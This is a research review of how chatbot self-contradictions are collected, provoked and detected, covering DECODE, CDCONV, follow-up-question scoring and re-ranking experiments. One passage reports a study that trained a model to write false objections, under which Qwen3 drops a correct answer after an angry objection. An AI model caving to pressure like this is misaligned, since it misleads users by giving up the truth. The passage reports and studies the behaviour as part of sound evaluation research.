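The human–bot test is the only part in which chatbots produced the contradictions. Workers chatted with various chatbots from around 2020, including several versions of BlenderBot, and marked any message in which the chatbot contradicted itself. They sometimes goaded the chatbot into contradictions, as the researchers had instructed. Three more people then verified each label. In one conversation, the chatbot says it is a stay-at-home mother. When asked how many children it has, it replies that it doesn't have any yet but plans to get married soon.

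### Two designs for a detector

Nie and colleagues compared two ways of building a detector. Both take a language model already trained on large amounts of text and train it further on labelled contradictions. The resulting model, f, takes two pieces of text and returns the probability that the second contradicts the first.

The whole-history design joins all the earlier messages into one text, with markers to show who wrote each one, and compares it with the last message:

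p = f([u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁], uₙ)

The pairwise design compares the last message separately with each earlier message by the same speaker, and takes the highest result:

p = max { f(uᵢ, uₙ) : uᵢ ∈ S }

where S is the set of that speaker's earlier messages. Suppose a chatbot has written three messages before the current one, and the model returns 0.02, 0.91 and 0.10 for the three pairs. The result is 0.91. Either design reports a contradiction if its result is above a threshold, normally 0.5.

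The pairwise design has the advantage of showing which earlier message led the detector to flag a contradiction. The best pairwise detectors gave the right answer and identified exactly the right earlier messages in about 81% of the main test conversations.

Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely as the conversation gets longer. If each harmless pair has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold, and the pairs are independent, the chance of a false alarm is about 10% with five earlier messages and 26% with fifteen. The conversations in the human–bot test averaged about 12 messages in total, so they were not a strong test of this problem.

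These are the results for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, after training on DECODE:

| Test | Whole history | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Human–bot test | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Two messages added | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| Contradicted messages removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The whole-history design scored higher than the pairwise design on the main test, where guessing would score 50%. But on conversations with chatbots, the whole-history design's accuracy fell by 27 percentage points, while the pairwise design's fell by less than 9.

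Among the pairwise detectors, the one based on the language model BART did best on the main test, with 94.5%, but scored only 79.2% on the human–bot test, more than five points below the one based on RoBERTa. Scores on human-written contradictions were therefore a poor guide to which detector would work best on chatbots.

Training on DECODE did help, however. A pairwise RoBERTa detector trained on Dialogue NLI scored 76.5% on the main test, but that test favours detectors trained on DECODE, since people wrote DECODE's training and test examples under the same instructions. On the human–bot test, which is fairer, the detector scored 84.7% when trained on DECODE and 75.3% when trained on Dialogue NLI. Training on sentence pairs from photo captions and a broader successor collection gave 73.2%, so Dialogue NLI's rule-made pairs were only slightly more useful than pairs from outside conversation.

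### Removing the contradiction

The last row of the table helps explain why the whole-history detector did so badly on chatbots. Nie and colleagues built this test from conversations that ended in a contradiction. They deleted the earlier messages that the worker had marked, along with neighbouring messages so that the speakers still alternated. The last message stayed the same but no longer contradicted anything.

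In one case, a speaker describes being served Brussels sprouts and liver, and the other calls this disgusting. The second speaker later says that the same foods sound delicious. The deletion removes the first reaction, so the last message is consistent with everything else that speaker has said.

A detector that compares messages should change its answer. The whole-history detector still reported a contradiction in about 66% of these 2,011 conversations, while the pairwise detector did so in about 22%.

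The likely explanation is how Nie and colleagues built the training data. Workers wrote the last message of every contradictory conversation on request, while the other conversations ended with messages from ordinary talk. People who are asked to contradict something may write in a recognisable way, for instance by denying things more bluntly than usual. A detector can then do well on the main test by recognising the style of the last message, without finding what it contradicts. It fails when the contradiction is removed but the style remains. Nie and colleagues call these cues superficial patterns, but do not identify them.

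If a worker forgot to mark one of the contradicted messages, the contradiction would remain after the deletion and the test's label would be wrong. Deleting messages can also leave a conversation that doesn't flow, which might cause a detector to make mistakes. But both designs were tested on the same 2,011 conversations, so these problems can't easily explain a difference of 44 percentage points.

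The pairwise detector's 22% error rate suggests that such cues affected it too. When Nie and colleagues removed the other speaker's messages from the whole-history detector's input, its accuracy on the human–bot test rose only from 70.0% to 73.2%, so ignoring the other speaker doesn't fully explain the pairwise detector's advantage.

The test with two added messages is less informative. Nie and colleagues inserted an unrelated exchange between the contradiction and the message it contradicts, to see whether a longer history would make the contradiction harder to detect. In the pairwise design, an extra message can only raise the maximum contradiction score or leave it unchanged, so it can't make the detector miss a contradiction it would otherwise catch. An equivalent test on conversations without contradictions would have shown whether extra messages cause false alarms.

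Chatbots don't write contradictions on request, so cues that come from the request don't help detect their contradictions. This may partly explain why Sato and colleagues later found that a detector trained on DECODE was 95% accurate on human-written contradictions but only 54–66% accurate on model-generated ones.

### From balanced tests to whole conversations

Nie and colleagues also ran their detectors on every chatbot message in the human–bot conversations, where contradictions were much rarer than in the balanced tests.

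The best detector, the pairwise RoBERTa model trained on DECODE, found about 283 of the 381 contradictions (a recall of 74.28%). Its precision was 23.94%, which implies that it flagged about 1,180 messages, about 900 of them false alarms.

The 8,933 messages in these conversations include the ones that people typed, which don't count towards precision or recall. Nie and colleagues report that the detector flagged 22.9% of the chatbots' messages. If 1,180 messages are 22.9% of the total, the chatbots wrote about 5,160. The base rate among their messages was then about 7%, and the detector wrongly flagged about 19% of the messages that weren't contradictions:

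| | Contradictions | Other chatbot messages |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 283 | about 900 |
| Not flagged | 98 | about 3,880 |

The rarity of contradictions only partly explains the low precision. The same detector was 84.7% accurate on the balanced human–bot test. If it found 74% of the contradictions there too, it must have wrongly flagged only about 5% of the conversations without contradictions. At that rate, it would have raised about 230 false alarms in the full conversations, and its precision would have been about 55%. The rest of the drop comes from its higher false alarm rate in the full conversations.

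One reason for the higher rate may be that the full conversations include disputed cases. The detector flagged 74.3% of the messages that all three verifiers considered contradictory, which matches its recall on the 381. This suggests that the 381 are those unanimous cases, and that a message counted as "not a contradiction" even if the user and two of the three verifiers thought it was one. The detector flagged 46% of the messages that two verifiers considered contradictory and 44% of those that only one did. Some of the 900 false alarms are therefore messages that many readers would have objected to, though Nie and colleagues don't say how many.

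Precision would be lower still in conversations where nobody was trying to make the chatbot contradict itself. If 2% of a chatbot's messages were contradictions and the detector's error rates stayed the same, 1,000 messages would contain 20 contradictions. The detector would find about 15 of them and raise about 184 false alarms, so only one alarm in 13 would be correct.

Nie and colleagues suggest that the detector could still be useful for strictly blocking inconsistent messages, since its recall is fairly high. This depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A developer who blocked every flagged message would have to replace almost a quarter of these chatbots' messages, which is tolerable if the chatbot can produce a good alternative each time.

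### Comparing chatbots by their average score

A detector can be too unreliable to judge individual messages but still useful for comparing chatbots, because some of its errors cancel out over many messages. The best detector scores a randomly chosen contradiction higher than another randomly chosen chatbot message about 87% of the time.

Nie and colleagues calculated the detector's average score for each type of chatbot and compared it with the share of messages that people had marked as contradictions. The correlation was 0.81, so chatbots with worse detector scores also tended to have more messages marked as contradictions. They propose the average score as a cheap substitute for human evaluation.

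However, the detector's scores are meaningful only relative to each other. People found contradictions in roughly 4–12% of the messages, while the detector's average scores ranged from about 0.15 to 0.5. A developer who read an average of 0.3 as a 30% contradiction rate would greatly overestimate how often contradictions occur.

The comparison is also imprecise for chatbots with similar contradiction rates. Some types had written as few as 180 messages. At that sample size, if the true contradiction rate is 7%, chance would typically shift the observed rate by about two percentage points in either direction, a large error when the rates span only about eight points. The correlation was also measured on chatbots that nobody had tuned using the detector, and it may not hold once developers use the detector to improve their chatbots. The re-ranking experiment shows what can happen in that case.

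### Re-ranking with the detector

Nie and colleagues used their best detector to choose among replies from the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot. They took 176 points in the logged conversations, 76 where people had judged BlenderBot's original reply to be a contradiction and 100 where they had not. BlenderBot then wrote new replies at each point, with and without re-ranking by the detector.

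It generated candidate replies with beam search and top-k sampling. Beam search builds up several likely replies in parallel and keeps the ten best. Top-k sampling picks each next word at random from the model's 40 most likely words, so repeated attempts give more varied replies.

With top-k sampling, re-ranking cut the contradiction rate from 29.0% to 1.1% as measured by the detector, but only from 31.8% to 25.6% as judged by people.

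The main reason for this gap is that the same detector was used to choose the responses and to evaluate them. Re-ranking needed only one candidate at each point that the detector didn't flag, and it found one at 174 of the 176 points, which gives the 1.1% figure. Some of those candidates were consistent, but others were contradictions that the detector missed. It missed them again in the evaluation, so they counted as successes. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the detector's figures too optimistic.

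With beam search, the detector's count fell less, from 38.1% to 22.7%, because the ten candidates were often rewordings of the same reply. If the best one contradicted an earlier message, the others usually did too. The human count fell from 38.3% to 32.0%, about as much as with top-k sampling, so more varied candidates lowered the detector's count much further but the human count hardly any further.

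Missed contradictions alone don't seem to account for the whole gap. If 31.8% of candidates are contradictions, and the detector misses 26% of contradictions and wrongly flags 19% of other messages, as calculated above, then about 13% of the candidates it doesn't flag would be contradictions. The human count after re-ranking was twice that.

The two groups of conversations can be separated because the published version of the paper reports results for the 76 points on their own, and subtracting these from the totals gives the results for the other 100. The human figures here average the verdicts of three verifiers, so a reply that only one of them considered contradictory counts as a third of a contradiction. Nie and colleagues don't state that they scored all 176 points this way, but some of their percentages would be impossible otherwise.

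| Top-k sampling | Detector, before → after | People, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All 176 points | 29.0% → 1.1% | 31.8% → 25.6% |
| 76 points with an original contradiction | 42.1% → 2.6% | 66.2% → 39.9% |
| Other 100 points (calculated) | 19% → 0% | 6% → 15% |

Re-ranking clearly helped where BlenderBot had contradicted itself. But it seems to have made things worse where the original reply had been fine, and the same calculation for beam search gives a rise from about 10% to 19%. Nie and colleagues do not discuss this. It could partly be chance, since the figures come from only 100 points. The pairwise design could also contribute, because it never compares a reply with the user's messages and so can favour one that conflicts with them.

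The published paper gives the results for the 76 points in its main text and those for the mixed set in an appendix, whereas the 2020 preprint featured the mixed set. The published tables could easily give readers too favourable an impression of re-ranking, because most of a chatbot's messages in ordinary use are not contradictions. If the rates in the table held generally, re-ranking would reduce the total number of contradictions only for a chatbot that contradicted itself in more than about a quarter of its replies, and none of the chatbots in the study did so, even with people goading them.

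## Provoking chatbots into contradicting themselves

Ordinary conversations contain few contradictions, and those that people write on request may share a recognisable style. Researchers can avoid both problems by letting a chatbot write its own messages while steering the conversation towards points where it is likely to contradict itself. In Nie and colleagues' study, workers did the steering by hand, and later studies automated it. Stronger models have since replaced all the chatbots in these experiments, so the rates below describe older systems.

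The simplest method is to ask about the same thing twice. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016) reported that a chatbot gave inconsistent answers to questions about its age and studies. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), which covers the same work, includes the chatbot's two replies about its studies, first business and then psychology.

### Asking about what the chatbot has just said

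Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Inquiries about History*, turned this into an automatic procedure. Two chatbots talk to each other, and the procedure tests one of them after each of its messages:

1. A program looks for names, places, dates and similar details in the message. If it finds none, it skips the remaining steps.
2. A second model writes a question about one of the details. If the chatbot has said it would love to visit New York next year, the question is where it would like to visit next year.
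3. The chatbot answers.
4. An NLI model or a person judges whether the answer contradicts the original message.

The inserted question does not affect the rest of the conversation, so the procedure tests whether a chatbot contradicts a fact from its latest message. This should be about the easiest consistency test possible.

Li and colleagues tested four chatbots from around 2020: BlenderBot, Plato, DialoGPT and DialoFlow. They paired each chatbot with itself and with the others, and collected at least 200 conversations per pairing. Three annotators judged 50 conversations from each pairing.

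| Chatbot | Questions per conversation | Contradictory answers (people) | Contradictory answers (NLI model) | Contradictions per conversation (NLI model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 6.4 | 44% | 43% | 2.7 |
| DialoFlow | 4.4 | 41% | 36% | 1.6 |
| DialoGPT | 2.1 | 38% | 33% | 0.7 |
| Plato | 5.4 | 24% | 26% | 1.4 |

Plato had the lowest contradiction rate per question, but DialoGPT had half as many contradictions per conversation as Plato. DialoGPT mentioned fewer specific details, so the program had less to ask about. Li and colleagues rank the chatbots by the rate per question, which is the fairer measure of whether a chatbot stays consistent with what it has said. A user might still run into fewer contradictions with a vaguer chatbot.

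To check the ranking, three dialogue researchers from the same lab chatted with each chatbot and scored its consistency. All three ranked the chatbots in the same order as the table. However, they had been told to make the chatbots answer questions about the conversation again, which is what the procedure does automatically. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the automation works, but not that the ranking would hold in ordinary conversation.

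The method takes very little human time to produce contradictions. When student volunteers chatted naturally with the same chatbots, annotators found an average of 0.5 contradictions per conversation. Each conversation took about 246 seconds to hold and 59 seconds to check, so each contradiction took about ten minutes of human time. The automated conversations averaged 1.69 contradictions each and took 24 seconds to check, or about 14 seconds per contradiction.

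The natural conversations averaged 15 turns, so 0.5 contradictions per conversation is about 7% of the chatbot's messages if a turn means one message, or 3% if it means an exchange. Both figures are close to the 5% that Finch and colleagues found. The rate for answers to the inserted questions was 37%, roughly five to eleven times as high.

The NLI model's rates are close to the human ones partly because Li and colleagues counted an answer as contradictory if the model scored it above 0.15, the threshold that best matched the human labels. With a threshold of 0.5, the overall rate would have been 23.5% instead of 36.4%. Even at 0.15, the model's F1 was only 65.5%, and annotators disagreed with about a third of the contradictions it flagged. The overall rate was still about right because false alarms and misses happened to be about equally common.

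Annotators also considered about 7% of all the questions inappropriate, and about 12% of those put to BlenderBot. A confusing question can draw an answer that looks like a contradiction, so the three-point gap between BlenderBot and DialoFlow may not mean much.

### Imitating users who trip chatbots up

Zheng and colleagues built *CDCONV* after reading 200 ordinary conversations with two Chinese chatbots, EVA and PLATO (a relative of the chatbot described above). They found only about one contradiction per 30-turn conversation, but noticed that contradictions were more likely when the user wrote something short and uninformative, asked about earlier messages, or asked for similar information twice.

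They then imitated these behaviours automatically. Each conversation in *CDCONV* has four messages: an opening that a person wrote, the chatbot's reply, an automatically chosen or generated second message from the user, and the chatbot's second reply. The user's second message is one of the following:

- A reply of at most three Chinese characters, such as a hesitation.
- A question about a detail in the chatbot's first reply or the user's opening message. Zheng and colleagues reworded most of the questions about the user's message to begin "Do you know", because the originals sometimes sounded unnatural.
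- A paraphrase of the opening question, made by translating it into English and back.
- The opening question with a word replaced by a synonym or antonym, or with a negation added.

In one conversation, the chatbot says it likes black, white and grey. Asked which colours it hates, it names blue and grey.

Annotators discarded conversations that were not fluent or in which the chatbot's second reply ignored the question. The fluency check removed 39% of the antonym questions. Of about 17,000 conversations, 11,660 remained, and 4,351 of these (37%) ended in a contradiction. About 70% of the contradictions were conflicts with the history, 18% were role confusion and 12% were within a single message. In the 200 ordinary conversations, only 54% of the contradictions were conflicts with the history. The triggers therefore changed the mix of contradictions as well as their number, probably because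 most triggers ask about something already discussed.

A chatbot wrote the last message of every conversation in *CDCONV*, contradictory or not, so detectors can't rely on the stylistic cues that probably helped them on DECODE. Models trained only on general Chinese NLI data were about 65% accurate, barely better than the 63% they would have scored by never reporting a contradiction. After further training on *CDCONV*, the best model that compared only the chatbot's two replies reached 77.5%, and the best that read all four messages reached 78.6%.

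The most accurate detector, at 80.4%, used three classifiers in sequence, one for each type of contradiction, and gave each only the messages relevant to its type. It still did badly at naming the rarer types, with an F1 of 48% for role confusion and 33% for contradictions within one message, compared with 71% for conflicts with the conversation history.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that context is critical for detecting contradictions. Their examples support this, but the gain from reading all four messages was only one to three percentage points, and some of it may come from a shortcut. Of the conversations with a "Do you know" question, 60% ended in a contradiction, compared with 33% of the others. A program that reported a contradiction in every conversation with such a question, and in no others, would be 66% accurate without reading the chatbot's replies. A model can learn this pattern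 only if it sees the user's messages as well as the chatbot's replies.

### How the choice of question changes the rate

These are the shares of *CDCONV* conversations that ended in a contradiction, calculated from the published counts:

| User's second message | EVA | PLATO |
|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 17.5% | 30.5% |
| Question about the chatbot's reply | 43.0% | 32.5% |
| Question about the user's message | 47.7% | 44.7% |
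| The same, beginning "Do you know" | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Paraphrase | 31.8% | 31.5% |
| Synonym | 33.5% | 28.1% |
| Antonym | 43.6% | 24.4% |
| Negation | 40.3% | 25.0% |

Short replies mostly caused role confusion, probably because they give the chatbot nothing to respond to. All the other triggers mostly caused conflicts with the dialogue history.

Which chatbot looks more consistent can depend on the messages used to test it. When tested only with short replies, EVA contradicts itself or the user in 91 of 520 conversations (17.5%), compared with 304 of 996 (30.5%) for PLATO. With only "Do you know" questions, the ranking reverses, with contradictions in 552 of 803 conversations (68.7%) for EVA and 541 of 1,018 (53.1%) for PLATO. In a test that mixed the two, EVA would look more consistent if more than about 55% of the messages were short replies, and PLATO would otherwise.

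Small differences in wording may matter too. In the chrysanthemum example described earlier, the user's question began "Do you know", which invites the answer "no" in a way that the plain version does not. This may explain part of the difference between the third and fourth rows of the table, although the questions in those rows also differ in other ways.

In *What Was Your Name Again?*, Lotfi, De Bruyn and colleagues (2022) found similar effects within a single model. They took conversations from Persona-Chat and added questions about facts in the speaker's persona or earlier messages, either right after the fact came up or two turns later. They put 18,633 such questions to a small version of BART trained on Persona-Chat.

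On yes/no questions about the persona, the model was wrong 12% of the time when the right answer was "yes" and 35% of the time when it was "no". Its overall error rate was 20%, but "yes" was the right answer to nearly two thirds of the questions. With equal numbers of each, the rate would have been about 23%. Most of the errors were replies that contradicted themselves, such as "yes I work at a school" when the model was asked whether it worked at a bar.

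The model did much worse on facts from earlier messages. It scored 0.57 out of 1 on yes/no questions, not far above guessing, and 0.35 on open questions such as what its name was. When Lotfi and colleagues hid the original message and restated the fact as a clean sentence at the start of the model's input, the score on open questions rose to 0.79. Much of the problem was therefore finding the fact in the conversation rather than answering the question. The scoring was also strict, counting vague replies such as "I don't know" as inconsistent.

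For these reasons, a provoked rate can't be read as a rate in ordinary use. The ordinary rate is a weighted sum over the kinds of message that users send:

ordinary rate = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + …

where qₜ is the share of user messages of kind t, and rₜ is the share of the chatbot's replies to them that are contradictions. Provoking a chatbot gives an estimate of rₜ for the kinds that researchers chose to test, but says nothing about qₜ. If 2% of users' messages ask about something the chatbot has just said, and 37% of the answers are contradictory, these questions add 0.7 percentage points to the ordinary rate. If 10% of messages do, they add 3.7 points. Only ordinary conversations can show which is closer.

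Provoked rates are better suited to comparing chatbots, as long as each chatbot gets the same kinds of question. Li and colleagues needed about 100 conversations per pairing to reproduce the researchers' ranking 95% of the time. Ordinary conversation, where contradictions are rarer, would probably require many more.

### One question in several wordings

Another approach is to ask the same question in several ways and count the different answers. In *Automatic Detection of Inconsistencies and Hierarchical Topic Classification for Open-Domain Chatbots*, Rodríguez-Cantelar, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues (2023) began with 15 questions on subjects such as jobs and favourite books, each with about six paraphrases. Four chatbots, including two versions of BlenderBot 2, gave an average of four different answers per question.

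The researchers then had GPT-4 write 15 new questions, with seven paraphrases each, to test a second group of chatbots. The study's preprint reports averages of 5.1 different answers for DialoGPT, 4.6 for ChatGLM, 3.7 for BlenderBot 3 and 3.4 for GPT-4. GPT-4 was the most consistent, but its lead over BlenderBot 3 was smaller than one might expect given how much more capable it was.

Different answers are not always contradictory. When asked how it unwinds after a long day, GPT-4 mentioned books, films, warm baths and meditation in various combinations. Annotators counted these as several different answers, but a person could easily do all of them. Paraphrases can also change the question. GPT-4 named Spider-Man as its favourite superhero in seven of eight replies. It named Harry Potter in the other reply, but that question asked which "fictional hero" held a special place in its heart, and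 a fictional hero need not be a superhero. Its answers about its dream holiday are a more convincing case, since they included New Zealand, Bora Bora, the Amalfi Coast and Santorini. But such answers are self-contradictions in the sense used here only if the chatbot gives them in the same conversation.

Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues also tried to count the answers automatically, by grouping those with similar meanings. On the second group of chatbots, the mean squared error was about 3.3. The human counts averaged 4.2, with a spread of 1.3. If that spread is a standard deviation, always guessing the average would have been more accurate than the automatic count, with a mean squared error of about 1.7.

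Multiple-choice questions avoid some of these difficulties because only one answer is correct. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave a range of language models six wordings of each benchmark question. In 15–30% of cases, a model chose at least two different answers, so at least one was wrong. However, these were exam-style questions rather than conversations.

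### Whether any candidate reply is consistent

Re-ranking can remove contradictions only if the chatbot produces at least one consistent candidate. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022), in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, tested how often this happens. They turned NLI sentence pairs into short conversations in which the chatbot has supposedly just said, for example, that it is in North Carolina. The user then asks either "Are you in North Carolina?" or "Aren't you in South Carolina?" A classifier labelled each of the chatbot's ten candidate replies as a yes or a no, which determined whether the reply was consistent or contradictory.

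They calculated two measures. Certainty is the share of lists that contain at least one consistent reply. Variety is the average share of consistent replies within those lists. Multiplying them gives the share of all candidates that are consistent. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot on questions where the right answer is "no":

| Method | Certainty | Variety | All candidates consistent (calculated) | Questions used, of 2,000 |
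|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 76.8% | 73.7% | 57% | 1,403 |
| Diverse beam search | 98.1% | 47.8% | 47% | 882 |
| Nucleus sampling | 99.4% | 46.2% | 46% | 684 |
| Extra ordinary training | 99.6% | 75.9% | 76% | 1,871 |
| Extra unlikelihood training | 93.7% | 96.8% | 91% | 1,811 |

With beam search, all ten candidates were contradictory for 23% of the questions, so re-ranking could not have produced a consistent reply to those questions even with a perfect detector.

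Diverse beam search and nucleus sampling, which produce more varied candidates, almost always included a consistent one. Their results are close to those of a chatbot that answers yes or no by tossing a coin. About half of that chatbot's answers would be right, and a list of ten would contain at least one right answer 99.9% of the time. With these two methods, a good detector would almost always have a consistent candidate to choose, but a poor detector would be choosing from more contradictions than before.

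Sato and colleagues found that unlikelihood training, described earlier, made 91% of the candidates consistent, compared with 76% for ordinary training on the same kind of question. Both models were trained on questions built from the same templates, so the gain might be smaller in free conversation.

The rows of the table also cover different sets of questions, because Sato and colleagues dropped a question if any of the ten replies was neither a clear yes nor a clear no. Lists of varied replies are more likely to include such a reply, so only about a third of the questions remained for nucleus sampling. Those questions may have been unusually easy to answer clearly, which makes small differences between the methods hard to interpret.

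### Questions that adapt to the chatbot

Fixed tests can stop provoking contradictions as chatbots improve. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 73 factual questions from a test published in February 2024. After the model answers correctly, the user wrongly objects to see whether it abandons its answer. The test's original objections worked on 21% of the questions with Mistral 0.3, an older model, but on at most one of the 73 with Llama 3.1 and three sizes of Qwen3.

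The researchers then trained a small language model to write the objections, rewarding it whenever the other model abandoned its answer. A single objection from the trained model succeeded 46% of the time against Llama 3.1 and between 18% and 52% of the time against the Qwen3 models. Without this training, the small model's objections succeeded less than 3% of the time. In one conversation, Qwen3 correctly answered that Novak Djokovic won the 2021 Australian Open and kept that answer after the first objection. After a second, angrier objection, it apologised and named Alexander Zverev instead.

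The model was inconsistent here, because it gave up a correct answer when the user had offered no good reason to change it. But since it withdrew that answer, it did not contradict itself by the definition used here. The success rates reflect how well the search worked more than how often users would see the problem, because the small model trained on the same 73 questions over thousands of attempts and tended to settle on whichever kind of objection worked best. The near-zero scores on the original test are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because they show only that the newer models can resist those particular objections.

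*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates the method of asking and comparing by using language models to write questions for each persona and to check each line of a conversation against everything the same speaker said before. The judging model lists any earlier lines that clearly conflict with the current one. This removes the restriction to names, places and dates, but the results depend on how well the judging model recognises a contradiction.

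## Why a few hundred examples were too few, and how a large collection was built

Researchers can collect chatbots' own contradictions by provoking them, but until 2023 they had few in English. The main collection was the 382 contradictions in Nie and colleagues' human–bot test, gathered to test detectors. Sato and colleagues argue that these were too few to show what provokes contradictions. They also argue that the shortage forced developers to train detectors on contradictions made by people or rules, which differ from the ones chatbots make.

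In the preprint of their paper, they describe their collection as the first with more than 1,000 human-labeled chatbot contradictions. *CDCONV* already had 4,351, though in Chinese and from only two chatbots, so the shortage was less severe than this suggests.

### How many replies it takes to find a pattern

Suppose chatbots contradict themselves in 33% of their replies to questions containing the word "how", and in 30% of their replies to other questions. Sato and colleagues eventually found differences of about this size. The number of replies needed in each group to detect such a difference is roughly

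n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two contradiction rates. Setting z₁ to 2.33 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 1% in a one-sided test, which is the standard Sato and colleagues used. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The first term is then about 10.04, the sum in square brackets is 0.431, and the squared difference is 0.0009, so n is about 4,800 replies per group.

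A few hundred cases can still reveal stronger patterns. The earlier collection had 382 contradictions and 382 non-contradictory messages. Suppose some feature of the user's question, such as asking for a reason, appeared before 30% of the contradictions and 20% of the other messages. By the same formula, detecting that difference would take about 370 of each, slightly fewer than the collection had. But such a feature would have a large effect, raising the contradiction rate from 30% without it to about 42% with it. Sato and colleagues are therefore right that the collection was too small to reveal subtle triggers, though it could have revealed a few obvious ones.

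The figure of 4,800 also assumes that every reply is a separate piece of evidence. Sato and colleagues collected eight replies to each conversation, one from each of eight models, and some conversations are harder than others. If all eight models always succeeded or failed together, eight replies would be worth no more than one. In less extreme cases, the number of replies needed grows by a factor of

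1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of replies per conversation and ρ is the correlation between them.

The finished collection allows a rough estimate of ρ. If the eight models' contradictions had been independent, about 5% of the conversations would have produced none. Nearly a fifth actually produced none, which fits a correlation of about 0.2. Some of this correlation probably comes from the labelling, because each worker judged all eight replies to a conversation, and a strict worker would flag more of them. With ρ at 0.2, the factor is 2.4, and each group needs about 11,500 replies to 1,440 conversations. Sato and colleagues allowed for the correlation by counting the contradictions for each conversation and comparing the averages, instead of treating every reply as independent.

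Training a detector requires a different standard for how many examples are enough. In a Japanese paper on the project, *雑談応答生成モデルによる矛盾応答の大規模収集*, Sato's group (佐藤, 赤間 and colleagues, 2024) explains that it wanted about 10,000 contradictions because one guideline gives roughly that number as the minimum for training language models reliably. The group had already collected about 2,500.

佐藤, 赤間 and colleagues (2023) built the smaller collection in a trial run of the method, reported in *Follow-up質問による矛盾応答収集の提案*. It had 2,517 contradictory replies and 2,410 others, from four chatbots. Further training on replies from three of the chatbots made a DECODE-trained detector 1 to 9 percentage points more accurate on the fourth. Even a collection well below the guideline therefore helped somewhat, which gave reason to hope that a larger one would help more.

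### Why follow-up questions

Few contradictions arise when people only exchange greetings, so Sato and colleagues chose conversations that ended in a follow-up question, which asks for more about something the other speaker has already said. For example, if someone says she lives in the US, a follow-up question would be "Where in the US?"

Earlier studies had shown that chatbots often contradict themselves when they have to repeat a fact or opinion. People seldom ask each other to repeat things in ordinary conversation, but they often ask follow-up questions, which also make the chatbot refer back to what it has said.

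To check this idea, Sato and colleagues read 50 of Nie and colleagues' 382 contradictions and found that 25 (50%) answered a follow-up question. The Japanese paper from 2023 reports 42% for a sample of the same size from the same source. A sample of 50 can easily be off by ten percentage points or more, so the two figures are compatible. In the 2023 sample, the remaining contradictions responded to many other kinds of message, none of them common.

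This is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither figure is accompanied by the share of *sound* replies that answered a follow-up question. If that share was also about half, follow-up questions were no riskier than other messages. Nie and colleagues' workers had also sometimes been trying to make the chatbots contradict themselves, and asking about something a chatbot has said is an obvious way to do that. To test the idea directly, the researchers first had to find a large number of follow-up questions.

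### Scoring a question with probabilities

A classifier trained on labelled follow-up questions would tend to find only the kinds it had been trained on. Sato and colleagues used BlenderBot instead, relying on the probability it gives to any message in a given conversation. Their score, which they call FQness, is

FQness = P(u | C without M) / P(u | C without r)

Here u is the message containing the question, and C is the conversation before it. r is the statement the question might be following up, made up of all the sentences in one of the other speaker's earlier messages except those ending in a question mark. M is whatever came between that message and the question. If u follows up r, deleting r should make u less likely but deleting M should not, and both effects raise the ratio.

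In Sato and colleagues' illustration, one speaker says she lives in the US and asks where the other lives. He says he lives there too, she says she would like to meet him, and he asks where in the US she lives. To show the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose BlenderBot gives his question a probability of 1 in 10,000 after the full conversation. Deleting the two messages between her first message and his question raises this to 1 in 1,000, while deleting only her statement that she lives in the US lowers it to 1 in 50,000. FQness is then 0.001 / 0.00002, or 50. If he had instead asked about her plans for the day, and that question had a probability of 1 in 2,000 after either deletion, FQness would be 1.

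The illustration also shows that the score will be too low whenever the speakers have repeated the fact. After the researchers delete her statement, the conversation still contains his remark that he lives in the US *too*, so BlenderBot can partly infer what is missing. This is less of a problem when the question comes straight after the statement, because no messages in between can repeat it.

In the 2023 trial, Sato and colleagues used two separate scores, one for deleting the statement and one for deleting the messages between the statement and the question. Each was the logarithm of a ratio, and adding them gives the logarithm of FQness. Their paper includes some scores for questions that come straight after the statement, where FQness depends only on deleting the statement. In a conversation about wine, one speaker mentions having enjoyed a gewürztraminer, and the other replies, "What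 in tarnation is a gewurztraminer?" The reply scored 53.6, so if the logarithm is natural, the reply was about 10²³ times as likely with the statement as without it.

The number is so large because the probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its words, and a model would be very unlikely to guess "gewürztraminer" if nobody had mentioned it. At the other end of the scale, one speaker says that Japan specialises in sushi, and the other asks where in Japan the first speaker ate fried octopus. This scored −32.4 because the question responds to something other than the latest message.

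As the wine example suggests, questions that repeat rare words get higher FQness scores. The score is also not adjusted for length, so long messages can reach more extreme values than short ones. The highest-scoring questions may therefore be unusual even among follow-up questions. The 2023 paper does not measure how many of its selected questions were follow-ups, on the grounds that what mattered was whether they provoked contradictions.

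### Testing the score before using it

Sato and colleagues tested this in a pilot. They took 250 conversations with the highest FQness and 250 random ones that also ended in a question. In each set, the question came one message after the statement in 100 conversations, three messages after it in another 100, and five messages after it in 50. Seven models replied to every conversation, and ten crowd workers judged whether each reply contradicted the statement. These are the results for all three distances together, with 1,750 replies in each set:

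| Workers who saw a contradiction | Random questions | High-FQness questions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 | 538 (31%) | 634 (36%) |
| At least 2 of 10 | 164 (9.4%) | 292 (16.7%) |
| At least 3 of 10 | 70 (4.0%) | 156 (8.9%) |
| At least 4 of 10 | 24 (1.4%) | 83 (4.7%) |

Questions with high FQness scores produced more contradictions than random questions, and the gap grew as more workers had to flag a reply for it to count. They produced only 1.2 times as many when one flag out of ten was enough, but 3.5 times as many when four were required. The stricter counts are more informative because a single worker may have misread the reply. The high-FQness questions also produced more contradictions at each distance considered separately.

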